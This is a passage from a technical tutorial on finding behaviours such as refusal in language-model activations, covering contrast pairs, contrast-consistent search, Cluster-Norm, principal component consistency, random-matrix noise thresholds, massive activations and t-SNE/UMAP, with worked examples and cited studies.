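Length, language and format need the same treatment. If behaviour, topic, length, language and format each have two values, there are 32 combinations, so 32 prompts could cover each once. Another option is to choose eight combinations that balance every pair of variables and write five prompts for each. But one variable can then coincide with a combination of two others. For example, the refused prompts might all be either long and French or short and English.

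A researcher can choose the topic of a prompt but not whether the model will refuse it, so they have to write more prompts than they need, run them all, and select enough for each combination of topic and refusal. Some combinations may be hard to find, such as harmless requests that the model refuses. It is easier to hold a variable fixed, for instance by writing only in English, but then the result applies only to English prompts.

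### Matched pairs

A matched pair is two prompts that are as alike as possible except for the behaviour. For example, the model might refuse to explain how to pick a neighbour's lock but explain how to pick one's own. Subtracting each pair's mean is the same as the topic correction, with 20 topics of two prompts each.

The subtraction leaves two mirror-image vectors per pair, so the data amount to 20 differences. If the researcher knows that each pair contains one refusal, clustering the differences only has to identify which prompt was refused. Taking a difference doubles the noise variance, but it also doubles the distance between the two possible answers, which quadruples the squared distance. The threshold therefore falls from 40 to about 29, even with only 20 rows.

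Comparing paired prompts removes only the features that both prompts share. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (Schouten and Bloem, 2025) gives an example from a dataset in which a model must choose the more plausible cause or effect of an event. Each pair contained the same question with different answers, and the researchers looked for a direction in Llama 2 7B's activations that separated right answers from wrong ones. The strongest direction instead separated pleasant outcomes from unpleasant ones, because the two answers often also differed in sentiment. The next strongest direction predicted the right answer with 70% accuracy.

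### When another feature is more prominent

Much of the evidence comes from attempts to find what a model represents as true without using labels. Burns and colleagues introduced an influential method in 2022. They append opposite answers, such as "Yes" and "No", to each question and record an activation vector for each version, giving a contrast pair. They subtract the mean "Yes" vector from each "Yes" vector, do the same for "No", and look for structure in the differences between paired vectors. Their main algorithm, contrast-consistent search (CCS), trains a probe to assign the two versions probabilities that sum to 1 and are far from 0.5.

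Farquhar and colleagues proved in 2023 that some probe can meet this goal perfectly for any yes-or-no property of the questions, so the goal doesn't single out truth. They then tested what the methods find in practice, including in the "Banana" and "Shed" experiment. In these tests, k-means and principal component analysis also used the differences within contrast pairs.

In a more realistic test, Farquhar and colleagues randomly added either "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative" to each film review. The prompts also introduced Alice as an expert whom everyone copies. CCS, k-means and principal component analysis all predicted Alice's opinion accurately but did poorly on the review's actual sentiment. The researchers point out that these methods may have detected only whether the word at the end of the prompt matched the word in Alice's sentence, rather than a representation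 of her opinion. With T5-FLAN-XXL, a model trained to follow instructions, they had to state Alice's view five times to get a similar effect.

In another test, Alice gave no opinion on the text in question, but earlier examples in the prompt showed her giving wrong answers whenever the topic was a company, because she disliked capitalism. Almost half the CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting values, predicted her wrong answers. K-means and principal components mostly identified the correct topic, although a plot of the activations showed groups for both distinctions.

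The results also depended on wording that all the prompts shared. In Chinchilla, k-means and principal components did poorly with a plain template on questions designed to catch common misconceptions. They did better when the template told the model to interpret each question literally, whether or not it also mentioned a fictional professor. The two other models showed no consistent pattern of this kind. These methods can therefore miss a distinction with one template and find it with another.

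### Cluster-Norm and later tests

The random word still affected the difference between the prompts in a contrast pair, even though both ended in the same word. *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya and colleagues, 2024) offers a possible explanation. There is evidence that combinations of features, such as "exactly one of these two is present", have their own directions in a model's activations. The difference between the "positive" and "negative" versions can then depend on whether "Banana" or "Shed" follows. Subtracting a single average over the whole dataset leaves the "Banana" and "Shed" differences offset in opposite directions, forming two clusters.

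Their remedy extends the topic correction to nuisance variables that nobody has identified:

1. Average the two vectors of each contrast pair, which should leave no trace of which answer is true.
2. Cluster these averages with HDBSCAN, an algorithm that doesn't need the number of clusters in advance.
3. Within each cluster, rescale every neuron to mean 0 and variance 1, separately for the positive and negative versions.
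4. Take the differences and run the usual method.

They tested it on film reviews with Mistral-7B, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral AI.

| Added text | Method | Accuracy, one normalisation for all | Accuracy with Cluster-Norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | CCS | 53% | 77% |
| Random words | First principal component | 51% | 81% |
| Alice's opinion | CCS | 56% | 77% |
| Alice's opinion | First principal component | 68% | 69% |

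A classifier trained with labels reached 94% with the random words and 85% with Alice's opinion. Cluster-Norm clearly helped with the random words, but with Alice's opinion it helped only CCS. It did not change the effect of templates. On a set of true and false claims, the first component scored 66% with the plain template and 79% with either of the others, with or without Cluster-Norm. Laurito and colleagues couldn't reproduce the result with Alice's implied opinion on three smaller models. They suspect that only a larger model such as Chinchilla represents her bias strongly enough.

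With 40 prompts in 20 pairs, Cluster-Norm would be fragile. If it formed two clusters of ten pairs each, its estimates of each neuron's standard deviation would typically be off by about 24%. It also has to find the nuisance groups from only 20 averages, and could split the pairs based on noise instead. If the researcher already knows the topics, subtracting each topic's mean avoids that risk.

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested Cluster-Norm on school mathematics problems with Llama 3.1 8B. Each prompt gave a correct and an incorrect solution, and a professor endorsed one of the two at random. Cluster-Norm was not appreciably better than normalising the whole dataset at once. The professor's opinion lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points, while extra punctuation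 in one of the solutions usually lowered it by less than 5 and a change of tense by less than 2. The researchers suggest that the opinion lowered accuracy more because it is more prominent in the model.

Another test used statements from a fact-checking site, chosen so that accuracy and political leaning were unrelated. Even when the prompt asked whether a statement was true, almost every method gave answers that matched the statement's political leaning better than its accuracy. So stating the distinction of interest in the prompt doesn't ensure that the clusters will follow it.

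A distinction may also be too weak to find. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) tested an algorithm that searches for labels that are consistent and that a model can easily predict from one another. One test used pairs of poems with a hidden rule that the better poem was the one that mentioned the sun. With a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the algorithm did no better than guessing, although the rule is easy to check with a word search.

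### Choosing a token

Taking activations one token later can change which principal component shows a distinction. Schouten and Bloem used pairs of true and false statements about which country a city is in, and applied principal component analysis to the differences at layer 16. At the final word, the first component separated true from false with 99% accuracy. At the full stop that followed, the first component's accuracy was 51% and the second's was 97%.

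Averaging over all the tokens helps if the behaviour shifts every token's vector in the same way, because some of the noise cancels out. If only the last of 50 tokens carries the difference, averaging divides the gap by 50 and the squared gap by 2,500, but it divides the noise variance by only 50, even if each token's noise is independent. The last token is usually better for a decision that the model forms at the end of the prompt, such as refusing. An average is better suited to properties of the whole text, such as its topic, but it may also bring out nuisance variation that runs through the whole text.

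### Choosing a layer

Early layers are close to the input words, and later ones can hold more information about the response. In Lee's study, probes trained to distinguish coherent from incoherent statements had an average accuracy across the two classes of 50%, or chance, on the input to the first layer. Their accuracy was 69% at layer 12, 79% at layer 18 and 76% at the last layer.

Changing the layer may not remove a nuisance variable. Farquhar and colleagues found that the problem with Alice's stated opinion appeared at every layer of Chinchilla they tried.

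Plotting the clusters at every layer and keeping the clearest plot raises the chance of mistaking noise for real clusters. If noise has a 5% chance of producing convincing clusters at one layer, it has an 83% chance of doing so at least once in 35 independent layers. Layers are not independent, because each adds to the same running total, so the chance is lower than 83% but still well above 5%. Trying two token choices and three ways of scaling at each layer would raise the number of plots to 210. Lee corrected for the search by multiplying the p-value at the best of 35 depths by 35.

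In published work, researchers often use labels to choose a layer. Laurito and colleagues took their vectors from three quarters of the way through the model, after preliminary tests showed higher accuracy in the middle and later layers. Canavan and colleagues used the layer where CCS worked best on problems without added distractions. A researcher can choose a layer in the same way, using a separate set of prompts, before clustering the 40. Otherwise, the researcher has to include the search in the null model by choosing the best layer again for every simulated dataset.

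### Neurons with very large values

The unit-noise example gives each neuron the same influence on distances. In many real models, a few neurons take values thousands of times larger than the others, called massive activations. In *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*, Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026) ran 5,000 texts through recent open-weight models and found at least one massive activation in 20 of the 24 models in their main comparison. They used an earlier definition, which counts an activation as massive if it is larger than 100 and more than 1,000 times the median size of the values in the same vector.

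| Model | Largest value | Median size in the same vector |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 696,320 | 31.2 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 43,008 | 5.9 |
| Qwen3 8B | 17,664 | 3.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 13,248 | 5.0 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 167 | 0.2 |

The values also peak at different depths in different models. They rise sharply in the early or middle layers of Qwen2.5 and gpt-oss and stay high, but grow more gradually in Gemma and Qwen3.5.

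A large value affects distances only if it varies between prompts, because a constant cancels out when we subtract one prompt's vector from another's. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) describes massive activations as concentrated at a single token position and largely the same whatever the input. But a small relative change can still be large in absolute terms. If a neuron averages 10,000 across prompts with a standard deviation of 1%, or 100, its variance is 10,000, more than double the total noise variance of 4,096 in the running example. Adding this variance to one neuron would reduce the effective dimension from 4,096 to about 2, and the first principal component would align almost entirely with that neuron.

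Averaging over tokens can make an activation that is the same in every prompt vary with prompt length. Suppose a neuron's activation is 10,000 at the start marker, the first token of every prompt, and close to zero elsewhere. Its average is about 200 for a 50-token prompt and 250 for a 40-token one, which adds about 2,500 to the squared distance between the two prompts' averaged activations. This is a good reason to leave the start marker out of the average.

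A few directions can also dominate the activations of real models. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports that in models with very large activation values in the middle layers, one or two components could account for 50–90% of the variance in those layers, while models whose values grew gradually needed hundreds of components. Values reached about 8,000 in Qwen2.5 1.5B but only 30–40 in Llama 3 8B, so the problem may be milder in a model like the one in the running example.

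### Centring and scaling

Centring subtracts each neuron's mean over all the prompts. Distances between prompts stay the same, so k-means gives the same clusters, but inner products and cosine similarities can change completely. Suppose one neuron equals 1,000 for every prompt and the others contain only unit noise. Centring reduces the cosine similarity between any two prompts from about 0.996 to close to zero.

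Centring over all 40 prompts doesn't remove a difference between them, but centring subsets separately can. Canavan and colleagues centred the positive and negative versions of the claims separately, as Burns and colleagues had done. If every claim in the data is correct, all the positive versions are true and all the negative versions false, so this step should remove the difference in truth along with the difference in wording. CCS and principal components performed much worse on such data than on balanced data but, surprisingly, did about as well or better when every claim was incorrect.

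Dividing each vector by its length removes differences in length between vectors. At layer 12 of Gemma 3 4B, Lee found that the first principal component held 92.2% of the variance and was almost perfectly correlated with vector length. After rescaling every vector to length 1, Lee found that the first component held 26.1%. A plot of the original vectors would mostly have shown which prompts produced larger activations. But if the model's refusals differ from its other responses mainly in vector length, rescaling removes that difference. Rescaling also works poorly when a single neuron accounts for most of a vector's length, because each vector is then divided by roughly that neuron's value.

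Scaling divides each neuron's activations by their standard deviation over the prompts, so that every neuron has the same variance. This stops a few neurons from dominating, but it can hide a behaviour that shows up in only a few neurons. Suppose the squared gap of 100 comes from a single neuron whose two group means are 10 apart. With unit noise, the neuron's total variance is 26, so scaling reduces the distance between the means to about 2 and the squared gap to about 3.8, far below the threshold of 40. If the same gap is spread evenly over 4,096 neurons, scaling barely changes it. Scaling also magnifies the changes in neurons that hardly vary, even when those changes are meaningless.

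Some researchers set the neurons that cause the problem to zero instead. *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026) compared the directions that represent negation in four languages. In Gemma 3 4B and 12B, one neuron with very large values made the directions look much more alike, and in the 1B model it made them look less alike. The paper set that neuron to zero before calculating any cosine similarity in the Gemma models.

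Zeroing a neuron removes all the information it carries, which may include information about the behaviour. It may also remove a nuisance variable, since *Transformer MLP Gate Thresholds Are Couplings to a Carried Reference Direction* (2026) cites earlier work in which such neurons tracked how common a token was. Before clustering, a researcher can calculate each neuron's share of the total variance without labels or a plot. In the example where one neuron averages 10,000 and varies by 1%, that neuron accounts for 71% of the variance and the other 4,095 account for the rest.

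## Reducing dimensions with principal components

Before clustering, researchers often replace each prompt's thousands of neuron values with a few principal component scores. Keeping every component doesn't affect k-means, because it preserves the distances between prompts. With 40 prompts, this takes at most 39 scores per prompt, since the centred activations span at most 39 dimensions. Keeping only the first few components changes the distances, which helps if the discarded components are mostly noise and hurts if they contain information about the behaviour.

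### When a component points the right way

Suppose a researcher could run an unlimited number of prompts of the same kind. The axis along which their activations varied most would be the first true direction, and the second and later ones would follow in the same way. Forty prompts give only estimates of these axes, called sample directions. Jung and Marron define three things that can happen to a sample direction when the number of prompts stays fixed and d grows:

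- It is consistent if its angle to the true direction shrinks to zero.
- It is strongly inconsistent if that angle grows to 90 degrees, which is as wrong as a direction can be.
- It is subspace consistent if its angle to the flat space spanned by several true directions shrinks to zero. It may still match none of them individually.

Their simplest result concerns a single large variance. Suppose the variance along the first true direction grows like d^α, while the other variances meet the sphericity condition and have a sum proportional to d. If α is above 1, the first sample direction is consistent and all the others are strongly inconsistent. If α is below 1, all the sample directions are strongly inconsistent. This is because a prompt's coordinate along the first true direction has a typical size of d^(α/2), while the rest of its vector has a length of about √d, and the faster-growing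 part determines where the first sample direction points.

At α = 1, the variance along the first true direction grows at the same rate as d, and the angle between the sample direction and the true one settles at a value that depends on chance. Shen, Shen and Marron (2012) cite the formula for this case in *A General Framework for Consistency of Principal Component Analysis*. The squared cosine of the angle tends to X / (X + d/λ₁), where λ₁ is now the variance along the first true direction and X is a sum of n squared standard normal values, which averages n. With 40 prompts and a first variance one tenth as large as d, the squared cosine is around 40/50, so the cosine is about 0.9.

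These results are hard to apply to one model because α can't be determined from a single dataset. In the running example with a squared gap of 81, the first variance is 81/4 + 1, or 21.25. That value fits both a series with α = 0.37, in which the direction is eventually lost, and one with α = 1.

A researcher can estimate the balance between the three quantities, d/(nλ₁). Shen and colleagues show that as n grows, the first sample direction is consistent if this ratio shrinks to zero and strongly inconsistent if it grows without bound. More prompts can therefore make up for a smaller first variance, and vice versa. In the example, the ratio is 4,096/(40 × 21.25), or 4.8, which is far from both extremes, so we should expect the sample direction to be partly right.

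Subspace consistency matters when a nuisance variable is about as strong as the behaviour. Jung and Marron prove that if several leading variances all grow at the same rate, faster than d, the sample directions converge to the right subspace but can be rotated within it. Suppose 40 prompts cross two topics with two behaviours, with a gap of 10 between the topics and another of 10 between the behaviours. If the first component came out halfway between the two axes, the chemistry prompts the model refused would lie at about 7, the security prompts it complied with at about −7, and the other two groups at zero. The first component alone would match neither topic nor behaviour, although a plot of the first two would show all four groups. More prompts help here too. If the leading variances differ, even by a constant factor, Jung and Marron show that each direction becomes consistent when n also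 grows.

### Sorting prompts is easier than finding a direction

The first component can separate two groups correctly even when its direction is wrong. Yata and Aoshima show that it separates them once the squared gap outweighs the noise, which requires the squared gap to grow faster than √d when the noise is equal in all directions. Jung and Marron's condition for recovering the true direction is stricter, because the variance the gap produces must grow faster than d. If the squared gap grows like d^0.75, only the first condition is met. In the limit, the scores then sort every prompt correctly, while the component's direction ends up at right angles to the true one.

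Subtracting the midpoint leaves a table of activations that is the sum of a pattern and noise. The pattern is a column of 40 labels, each 1 or −1, multiplied by a row of 4,096 numbers that gives half the gap at each neuron. Statisticians call this a rank-one signal. Principal component analysis solves two estimation problems at once, using the scores to estimate the labels and the component direction to estimate the row. Both estimates use the same data, but the row has about a hundred times as many unknowns.

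Random matrix theory says how good each estimate is when n and d are large. Write s for gap²/4, the variance that two equal groups add, and c for d/n. With unit noise,

squared cosine with the true labels = (s² − c) / (s² + s)

squared cosine with the true direction = (s² − c) / (s² + cs)

and both are zero when s² is below c, which is the threshold from the section on gaps. Shen and colleagues attribute the formula for the direction to Nadler. The one for the labels follows from it by swapping the roles of prompts and neurons, and Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi derive limits for both vectors in a more general model. The only difference between the two formulas is the factor c in the second denominator. For 40 prompts in 4,096 dimensions, c is 102.4.

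| Squared gap | Cosine with true labels | Cosine with true direction | Prompts sorted correctly by the sign of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0 | 0 | 50% (guessing) |
| 61 | 0.72 | 0.27 | 85% |
| 81 | 0.85 | 0.35 | 94% |
| 160 | 0.96 | 0.51 | 99.9% |
| 640 | 0.99 | 0.78 | nearly 100% |

At a squared gap of 81, twice the threshold, the first component puts about 38 of the 40 prompts on the correct side. But its direction is still 69 degrees away from the true one, and 88% of its squared length is error. A random direction would be much worse, typically with a cosine of about 0.016 to the true direction.

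Even with the labels, the difference between the two group averages would have a cosine similarity of only about 0.41 with the true direction. At the same gap of 9, raising the first component's cosine similarity to 0.9 would take about 900 prompts.

### Reusing the direction

A researcher who has found a good split may want to use its direction on other prompts. They can monitor the model by scoring each new prompt along the direction and flagging those on the refusing side, or steer it by adding a multiple of the direction to its activations to change what it does. A cosine of 0.35 has very different consequences for monitoring and steering.

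Monitoring can work well. Along the estimated direction, the two groups of new prompts are 9 × 0.35, or 3.2, standard deviations apart, so a cut halfway between them puts 94% on the correct side. Under the formulas above, this always equals the accuracy on the original prompts, of which there are 40 here. Errors in the direction reduce accuracy only slightly because a new prompt's noise is spread over all 4,096 directions, with little of it along this one.

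But this assumes that the new prompts vary in the same way as the old ones and that the noise is equal in all directions. In a real model, the error in the direction tends to point towards whatever varied most among the 40 prompts, such as topic or length. If the new prompts have a different mix of topics, their scores can shift for reasons unrelated to refusing. So a direction that works well on prompts from the same source may not work well in use.

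The error in the estimated direction affects steering more, because moving an activation vector by the full gap of 9 along the true direction takes about 26 units of the estimated one. This also pushes the vector about 24 units at right angles to the difference between the groups. Since the noise along any single direction has a standard deviation of 1, no ordinary prompt would be that far out in that direction. The sideways push may have no effect, or it may change the model's responses in ways unrelated to refusing. Failed steering is therefore weak evidence against the clusters, because the groups can be real even if the estimated direction is poor.

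### Scores on the wrong scale

Even when the direction is right, the scores can have the wrong size. Shen, Shen and colleagues (2012), in *High Dimensional Principal Component Scores and Data Visualization*, study data in which the leading variances are far larger than d and differ in order of magnitude. With n fixed, the sample directions are then consistent, but the scores, scaled to have a variance of 1, are not. On a given component, every prompt's score is too large or too small by the same factor, √(n/X), where X is again a sum of n squared standard normal values.

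For 40 prompts, the scaling factor usually lies between about 0.8 and 1.3. It makes the numbers on the axis wrong but preserves the relative positions of the prompts, so the groups on a single component stay intact. However, each component has its own factor, so a plot of two components can be stretched in one direction, which could move a few borderline prompts to a different cluster.

Shen and colleagues illustrate this with 180 tissue samples measured at about 1,700 positions in one gene. A plot of the first two components seemed to show three clusters, so they coloured the clusters by hand and went back to the original curves. One group had very low activity throughout. The other two differed mainly in a single stretch of the gene, which was missing in one of them. The same check is useful for prompts, since someone can read the prompts in each cluster.

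The running example doesn't meet the conditions of their theorem, because its first variance is 21 and d is 4,096. Each prompt's score in the example also has its own error, so about two of the 40 scores have the wrong sign.

The component also exaggerates how far apart the original prompts are, because it was chosen to fit them, including their noise. Their scores average about 9.6 in one group and −9.6 in the other, with a standard deviation of 6 within each. New prompts scored along the same direction average only 1.6 and −1.6, with a standard deviation of 1. A cutoff at zero separates the groups equally well in both cases, but if a researcher used the original scores to set a threshold of 5, almost no new prompts would exceed it.

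### Explained variance and the number of prompts

The behaviour may appear in the second component or a later one, as the two types did in the leukaemia data, so the researcher has to decide how many components to keep.

A common rule is to keep enough components to explain some share of the variance, such as 90%. With few prompts, the share that the components explain depends mostly on n. In the running example, the first component explains about 3.0% of the sample variance when there are no groups and about 3.1% when the squared gap between groups is 81. Because there are only 39 components, each explains about 2.6% on average, even though the noise in any one true direction is 0.02% of the total. Reaching 90% takes about 35 components whether or not the groups exist.

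In this example, the first two components have variances of about 129 and 120, so a plot of them would look almost round. The sign of the first score sorts 94% of the prompts into the correct group, but neither the plot's shape nor the explained variance would reveal the groups.

A larger set of prompts has the same problem. *PLURIHARMS* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) contains 150 prompts that range from harmless to clearly harmful, each rated by 100 people. A model's activations on all of them would have at most 149 components, however many neurons the model has. If d were 4,096 and the activations were pure unit noise, the first component would explain about 0.9% of the variance, and it would take about 129 components to reach 90%. Noise alone could therefore produce the result "129 dimensions explain 90% of the variance", which a reader might mistake for a finding about how the model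 represents harm.

The choice of prompts also changes explained variance. For PluriHarms, Li and colleagues had a language model write versions of each request at 11 levels of harm, from 0 to 1. They deliberately selected borderline cases, so 64% of the prompts have levels between 0.4 and 0.6. If activations moved in a straight line as harm increased, this selection would produce only about an eighth of the variance along that line that an equal mixture of the two extremes would. The harm component could fall below the noise in the borderline set and stand out in the mixture of extremes, with the same model and the same representation. Since the levels are graded, a strong harm component in PluriHarms would more likely show a continuum than two clusters.

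### Comparing components with noise

A better rule keeps only the components whose variance is larger than noise would produce. For the running example, a researcher could simulate many 40 by 4,096 tables of unit noise and record the variance of the first component in each. This variance would average about 122 and exceed 125 in only a few per cent of the tables. When the squared gap is 81, the first component in the example has a variance of about 129, so the rule would usually keep it. The researcher can then compare the second component with the second components of the simulated tables, and so on, stopping at the first that fails.

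Real neurons have unequal variances, so a common variant shuffles each neuron's values separately across the prompts. This preserves each neuron's variance but breaks all correlations between neurons, including those that have nothing to do with groups. If topic or length affects many neurons together, the real data will have larger components than the shuffled data. Passing this test shows that the neurons vary together, which is true of almost any trained model.

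Random matrix theory provides a formula, the Marchenko–Pastur law, that replaces the simulation. If every entry of the table is independent noise with variance σ² and d exceeds n, the nonzero variances of the components should lie between σ²(√(d/n) − 1)² and σ²(√(d/n) + 1)². In the example, this range is 83 to 124, and components with variances above 124 count as signal.

Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues instead chose the number by its effect on behaviour. In Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2026), in *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions*, the researchers studied five categories of request that models tend to refuse, such as copyright violations and scams. For each category they found a few principal components, removed them from the model's activations and measured how far its preference between refusing and complying changed. These are the average changes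 in Gemma 2 9B, at the eighth layer from the end:

| Components removed | Change for the same category | Change for other categories |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 3.8 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 5.1 |

They kept two components because a third had no further effect on the category itself and increased the effect on the others. This test measures what components do instead of how large they are, so noise is less likely to pass it. Because the test also uses the model's behaviour, checking whether the clusters match that behaviour requires fresh prompts.

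The number of components removed can change a study's conclusions. Before comparing categories, Sharma and colleagues removed the components most closely related to the overall decision to refuse. They then tested whether categories with more similar components affected one another more. In Llama 3 8B, the correlation between similarity and effect was 0.54 after removing one decision component, 0.43 after two and 0.02 after four.

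### The equal-noise assumption in studies of language models

Some studies apply the random-matrix formula directly to activations. *Structure and Redundancy in Large Language Models* (Ettori, 2026) does this for two purposes, the first of which is compression. The method records a layer's activations on a small set of inputs, keeps only the directions whose variance exceeds the range expected from noise, and retrains the smaller network to imitate the larger one. In BERT-base, an older language model, this removed 80.9% of the parameters and raised average accuracy on three tasks by 1.8%.

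The second method tries to detect hallucinations, which are fluent but false statements. It computes the component variances for a moving window of recent tokens, measures how far they depart from the noise formula, and gives these measurements to a trained classifier. For a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, the classifier reached an AUROC of 0.894, compared with 0.871 for the best of four competing methods. An AUROC of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

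Neither result shows that the variances inside the range are noise. Retraining after each cut lets the network move useful information into the directions that remain. A classifier trained on labelled examples can use departures from the formula even if the formula describes noise in activations poorly. Ettori reports no direct test of how well the formula describes that noise.

The formula also needs a value for σ². The compression method starts from a chosen quantile of the observed variances and adjusts it to fit. Quantiles near the median gave the best balance between size and accuracy, and higher ones removed too much. The choice of quantile is still partly arbitrary, although Ettori (2026) contrasts "statistically grounded criteria" with ad hoc thresholds in *Spectral Geometry for Deep Learning*, a longer thesis on the same two methods.

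(The shorter text also places the threshold for the extra variance a signal adds at σ²(1 + √(d/n)). That is the threshold for the signal's total variance, including noise. The extra variance needs to exceed only σ²√(d/n), which agrees with the threshold for the gap used here.)

The cut-off fails when noise is unequal. Suppose a tenth of the 4,096 neurons have a noise variance of 5.5 and the others have 0.5, so the average is still 1. With 40 prompts and no groups, the largest component would have a variance of about 144. Several components would exceed the cut-off of 124, and a researcher would count them all as signal. The two groups in the running example produce a component with a variance of only about 129 under equal noise, so unequal noise like this could also stop it from being the largest.

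Scaling each neuron to the same variance fixes the problem in that example, but not when the noise is correlated. If the same total noise is spread equally across 50 directions, the largest noise component has a variance of about 370, three times the cut-off.

A researcher can test the assumption of equal noise on 40 prompts by setting aside the first few components and comparing the variances of the rest. If the assumption holds, the largest variance should be only about one and a half times the smallest. If the variances fall steeply instead, as they would with the massive activations and dominant directions described in the previous section, the formula's cut-off means little. The test takes only a minute and uses no labels, but it can't correct the analysis if the assumption fails.

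### Do the same components come back?

Another check is to repeat the analysis on different data, but comparing the directions of the first components can make a reproducible grouping look like a failure. According to the theory, at a squared gap of 81, the first components from two separate sets of 40 prompts would have a cosine of only about 0.12 with each other, even though each sorts 94% of its own prompts correctly.

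It is better to compare how components sort prompts than to compare their directions. The researcher can split the 40 prompts into two halves, with ten refusals in each or at random if the labels are hidden, and find the first component of each half. The two directions have a cosine of about 0.05, but the component from one half still puts about 83% of the other half's prompts on the correct side. Without labels, the researcher can check whether it sorts those prompts the same way as the other half's own component.

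Studies of language models have used different tests of stability and different criteria for counting two results as the same. Sharma and colleagues used the bootstrap, which draws a new training set of the same size from the old one, with repeats allowed. They ran each of the 60 training requests in a category twice, once with an instruction to comply and once with an instruction to follow safety policies, and took the difference between the two activation vectors at the last token. They removed the two decision components and kept the next two principal components, which span a plane. They measured overlap as the average squared cosine between two planes, which is 1 for identical planes and 0 for planes at right angles.

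| Model | Overlap across bootstrap samples, same category | Overlap between different categories |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.686 | 0.667 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.402 | 0.266 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.331 | 0.332 |

The first column is from the eighth-to-last layer and the second averages the last 12 layers, so the comparison is rough. Sharma and colleagues call the planes stable because the overlaps are 663 to 1,464 times higher than for random planes in the full activation space.

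That baseline is too low, because every bootstrap sample reuses the same 60 requests and so all its components lie within the roughly 59 dimensions those requests span. Two random planes in 59 dimensions overlap by about 0.03 on average, compared with about 0.0005 in the full space. The measured overlaps are still 10 to 20 times higher than 0.03, so some structure is stable. But in Mistral it is no more stable within a category than between categories, and an overlap of 0.33 is below the 0.5 expected of two planes that shared one direction and were otherwise orthogonal. Only Gemma shows a clear difference between the columns. Using new requests would be a harder test than resampling the same ones.

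The number of examples also limits how many components the analysis can return. Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*, looked for the part of a model's activations that represents a task the model has inferred from examples in its prompt. They gave Llama 3 8B prompts whose examples shared a relation between facts, and corrupted versions whose examples were inconsistent. Copying activations from the original prompts into the corrupted ones within a subspace of 68 to 73 dimensions restored 78.8% of the lost accuracy. Copying the other 4,000 or so dimensions restored none of it.

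That is good evidence that a small part of the activation space can carry most of a behaviour. But 40 prompts give only 39 principal components, too few to recover this whole subspace. In the simplified linear model that Tang and colleagues analyse, identifying an r-dimensional subspace requires at least r different tasks. Rewording the same task doesn't help, because the new prompts add nothing in the missing directions. If the estimated number of dimensions keeps rising as a researcher adds prompts, the earlier estimates reflected the number of prompts. An estimate that levels off well below n − 1, where n is the number of prompts, is more believable.

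Mallavarapu and Gu (2026), in *Sampling Reveals Style*, tested whether components recur under new random seeds. They sampled 30 completions of a single prompt and averaged each one's activations over the response tokens, so that completions of the same prompt gave different vectors. They kept the first two principal components and steered the model in both directions along each. A second model then labelled the difference between the resulting texts with one word, such as "formality". Repeating this for 20 prompts with nine seeds each produced 360 axes. For 82.5% of them, a matching label reappeared among the top two components for the same prompt.

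Here "matching" means that the two labels had similar meanings according to a text-embedding model. Mallavarapu and Gu didn't compare the directions themselves, so two different directions could both be labelled "formality" and count as a match. Some labels may also match because a judge limited to one word tends to reuse a few common ones. Counting how often labels match between unrelated prompts would show how much of the 82.5% this explains.

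The components were much more useful in some models than in others. The researchers asked people which aspects of style they would like to control for each prompt. In Qwen3.5-4B, 72.8% of the discovered axes matched one of these requests, compared with 35.3% in DeepSeek-7B-Chat, where the leading components mostly reflected structure and formatting. The method didn't control for response length, and differences in length could produce a large and perfectly repeatable component in any model. In early trials, directions built from labelled pairs of texts steered the models more strongly than the principal components. This fits the calculation above, in which most of a component's direction is error, but the labelled pairs also had the advantage of targeting a style chosen in advance.

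## Nonlinear maps and selected features

Besides using principal components, researchers can reduce the number of dimensions by drawing a nonlinear map or by keeping only a few neurons or other features that seem informative. A nonlinear map is designed to keep similar prompts together on a flat plot, but not to preserve the distances between them.

### How t-SNE and UMAP draw a map

The best-known nonlinear map is t-SNE, which van der Maaten and Hinton (2008), in *Visualizing Data using t-SNE*, designed to keep similar items close together in two or three dimensions. For n prompts it works like this:

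1. For each prompt i, give every other prompt a similarity proportional to exp(−D² / 2σᵢ²), where D² is the squared distance between their activation vectors. Scale the similarities so that they sum to 1.
2. Adjust σᵢ until the similarities have the perplexity that the user chose. Perplexity is 2 to the power of their entropy in bits. If ten prompts shared all the similarity equally, it would be 10, so it works as an effective number of neighbours.
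3. For each pair, average the two similarities (i to j and j to i) and divide by n, so that all the pairs together sum to 1.
4. Scatter the prompts near the centre of a flat map. Give each pair a map similarity proportional to 1 / (1 + r²), where r is their distance on the map.
5. Move the points in small steps to reduce the mismatch between the two sets of similarities.

The measure of mismatch penalises a map heavily for putting similar prompts far apart, but only slightly for putting dissimilar ones close together. Step 4 also stretches moderate distances, because 1 / (1 + r²) falls off more slowly than a bell curve. Van der Maaten and Hinton chose this formula because a flat map has too little room. In ten dimensions, 11 points can all be the same distance apart, but on a flat map only three can. Without the stretching, the points crowd into the middle, leaving no gaps between clusters.

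UMAP has a similar aim, which *The Information Geometry of UMAP* (2023) describes as preserving proximity between points in fewer dimensions. The user chooses a number k, and UMAP links each prompt to its k nearest neighbours. The link to the nearest neighbour has full strength. The other links are weaker the further those neighbours lie beyond the nearest one, at a rate that UMAP sets separately for each prompt. UMAP then arranges the points on a map by pulling linked prompts together and pushing others apart.

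### Neighbour counts with 40 prompts

Van der Maaten and Hinton give 5 to 50 as typical values for perplexity. With 40 prompts, perplexity can't exceed 39, and at 39 every similarity is 1/39, so the map contains no information about the activations. At 30, each prompt has 30 effective neighbours, but a group of 20 contains only 19 other prompts.

Small neighbour counts have a different problem. In the running example with a squared gap of 81, the first principal component sorts 94% of the prompts correctly, but a prompt's nearest neighbours are a much less reliable guide:

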